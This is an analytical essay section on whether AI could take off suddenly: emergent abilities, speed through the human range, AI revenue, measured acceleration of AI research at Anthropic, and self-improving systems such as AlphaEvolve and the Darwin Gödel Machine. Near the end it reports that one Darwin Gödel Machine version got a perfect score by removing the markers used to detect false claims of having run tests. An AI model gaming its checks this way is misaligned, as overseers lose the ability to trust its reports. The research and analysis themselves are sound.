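A model that improves steadily can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then everything at once if its test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that gave no such credit. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also made image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them more strictly.

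Their explanation shows why thresholds appear, but some thresholds are still real. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from one with most of its digits right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In such cases, a small increase in reliability has a large effect. Scores that give partial credit make the change easier to predict, but only if researchers measured the ability beforehand.

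Some abilities also develop abruptly during a network's training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that, in one short stretch of training, small language models acquire most of their ability to learn from earlier text in the same document. In the same stretch, the models form "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The change appears as only a small bump on the graph of the model's average error.

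Recent models show the same pattern on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Fable 5 88%. Their scores on the Capabilities Index were 150, 159 and 162. If Opus 4.5 scored just under 10%, and the odds of solving a problem grew by a constant factor with each index point, a curve through the first and last results would put GPT-5.5 at about 67%. This steep rise is therefore also close to what a smooth input would produce.

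These results support the premise that a modest improvement in an AI can make a large difference to what it can do, at least on individual tasks. The human case involved many new abilities, from cooking to spaceflight, but in AI the steep rises have come at different times for different tasks. This is why an average of 37 tests can be so regular. However, the average can't reflect an ability that none of the tests requires, and most of the tests have answers that are easy to check.

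### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Yudkowsky expects an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range to pass the top soon afterwards. In several games, progress through that range was slow. AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took about 49 years to get from a beginner's level to superhuman play, and that Go programs took more than 30. But image recognition programs took about three years to get from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's.

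On ARC-AGI-3, AI went from far below human performance to above it in less than six months. The best model scored almost nothing in March. In September, according to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the test is new, and its designers chose games that AI systems were bad at in early 2026. AI was already strong in many other respects by then, so one remaining weakness could disappear quickly. Progress in chess took longer because programmers started in the 1950s with hardly any computing power and had to wait for better machines.

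These times therefore reflect how fast developers were adding resources as much as how wide the human range is. They are evidence against the idea that the range is always narrow. But AI could still cross it quickly in AI research itself, where companies now spend far more than anyone ever spent on chess.

A single model's abilities can also be uneven. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. Eight days later, Epoch AI published a test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on work its own staff do. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, none of the models, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

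### Whether AI was useful before any threshold

The argument for a hard takeoff depends on AI being of little use below the threshold, so that the world has no chance to prepare. AI's commercial record is strong evidence against this, even though many of the figures are uncertain. Annualised revenue, for example, is a recent month's or quarter's income scaled up to a year, and companies usually announce it unaudited.

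OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure of nearly $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion at the end of July. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

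AI use has grown more slowly than AI revenue. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on their profits stayed at 37%. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Dean Yang found that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. They found no matching increase in downloads.

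If the two revenue reports are right, the companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. That shows customers will pay for AI that can't replace a whole worker, as Christiano expected, but it is far from a doubling of world output in four years. Yudkowsky's prediction that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much has also held up so far.

The figures can't rule out a later jump, because they cover only language models. Byrnes accepts that language models are useful but expects the decisive system to be a different kind of AI. As Christiano argued, though, such a jump is less likely in an industry this large.

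### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most about recursive self-improvement, mostly its own measurements. Its report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent at most before February 2025. This shows how the engineers work, but not how much faster the models improve, because writing code is only one part of research.

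In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does most of the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own work could affect the whole series. If the trend is real, it would help show how close AI is to running the research loop, but it can't show whether the loop would accelerate.

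The company's safety policy comes closer to addressing that question. It sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, meaning that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Doubling each researcher's output is not enough, because a company can write code twice as fast and still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

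Anthropic's answer changed over ten weeks in autumn 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, says the model is well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research is "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from the same month supports the same conclusion.

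METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic, where it had worked from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as measured by the company's own index of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

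METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Readers can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to know by how much.

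METR's estimate and the straight line in Epoch's index seem to conflict because they measure different things. Epoch follows the best public model from any company, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past and included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step, at the first Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The unreleased models make the curve bend upwards. If the gap between private and public models grows, a gradual acceleration could look sudden to people outside the companies.

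Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors in a filing that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model METR's figure refers to is only slightly more capable than Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 fell short. One reason to act on expectations is that test results always lag behind the research that produced them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

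This evidence doesn't establish that the multiplication factor k is above 1. If the pace is now 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added about 0.7 steps for every step that would have happened without it. A k of 0.42 would eventually produce that total, because 1/(1 − 0.42) is about 1.7, and the pace would then level off. A k above 1 would also fit if the first full round of feedback had not yet finished. Only a longer series can distinguish these two cases. To show that k is above 1, the pace would have to double again, and then double once more in less time.

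### Whether agents can do research on their own

This kind of speed-up can come from AI that helps people, whereas an intelligence explosion would need AI that can also replace their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' own authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

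Two cases, judged by people who already had their own answers, are weak evidence of how often agents fail. They do show what kind of failure to look for, since the code worked but the research was not good enough. Similarly, Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delays mean much, because nobody outside the company can verify them. If Anthropic keeps to the delays, each round of the feedback loop will take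 longer, but k will not change.

### Experiments with culture and self-modification

Researchers have also built small versions of the processes at issue, in which they can see every generation. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested whether AI agents can accumulate culture. Their agents learned by trial and error in simple artificial worlds. In one, an agent had to visit coloured goals in an order it didn't know at the start.

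Each new generation could watch an agent from the previous one at work, but only some of the time, and less and less as it went on, so it also had to explore by itself. In one version of the experiment, the agents' weights stayed fixed and each generation began with an empty memory, so the generations accumulated knowledge of a particular world. In the other, they accumulated skill, because every generation was a new network trained from scratch.

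In both versions, later generations did better than earlier ones, and better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Agents that trained with a nearly perfect model to imitate relied on it too much and explored too little, while agents that trained with a very unreliable one learned to ignore it.

This is the repeated improvement that experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees have not produced. It supports the view that accumulation depends on how learners combine copying with invention, and doesn't require exceptional individuals. It can't show that culture would boost today's large models as it boosted humans. Each world had a best possible solution, so the gains had to stop, and the researchers had arranged for each generation to meet the previous one.

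AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, accumulates ideas in the form of computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, other software runs and scores each new version, and the system saves the best versions in a database as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also improved part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses.

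That makes it a real case of AI improving its own development. The change made one key operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A 1% saving per round is far too small to keep the improvement going by itself. Many such savings could add up, but AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the result automatically. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues later tried it on 67 problems, it usually rediscovered the best known answer and sometimes found a better one.

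The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, goes further towards redesigning itself. Jenny Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent that could edit its own harness. The system tested each new version on fixing real software bugs and kept a growing archive of versions, any of which could become the parent of another. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

The score still reached 39% when the original agent made all the changes, so that the system never got better at modifying itself. About 19 of the 30 points gained therefore came from ordinary search, and 11 from self-improvement. The score reached only 23% when the system kept just its latest version instead of an archive, so keeping a variety of versions contributed more than self-improvement did. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, which limits how far such a process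 can go. A single run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The machine also found a way to raise its score without doing what the researchers wanted. They asked it to stop its agents from claiming to have run tests they hadn't run, and used special markers to detect these false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so that false claims could no longer be detected.

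*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wenyi Wang and colleagues, October 2025) reports a related problem with choosing parents. An agent's own score on the bug-fixing test was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Judging each agent by the results of all its descendants so far produced better agents with less computing. This supports Christiano's point that what a process selects for matters. But developers who select for useful systems are not automatically selecting for systems that are good at improving themselves, so self-improvement could be one of the neglected skills that improve late and quickly.
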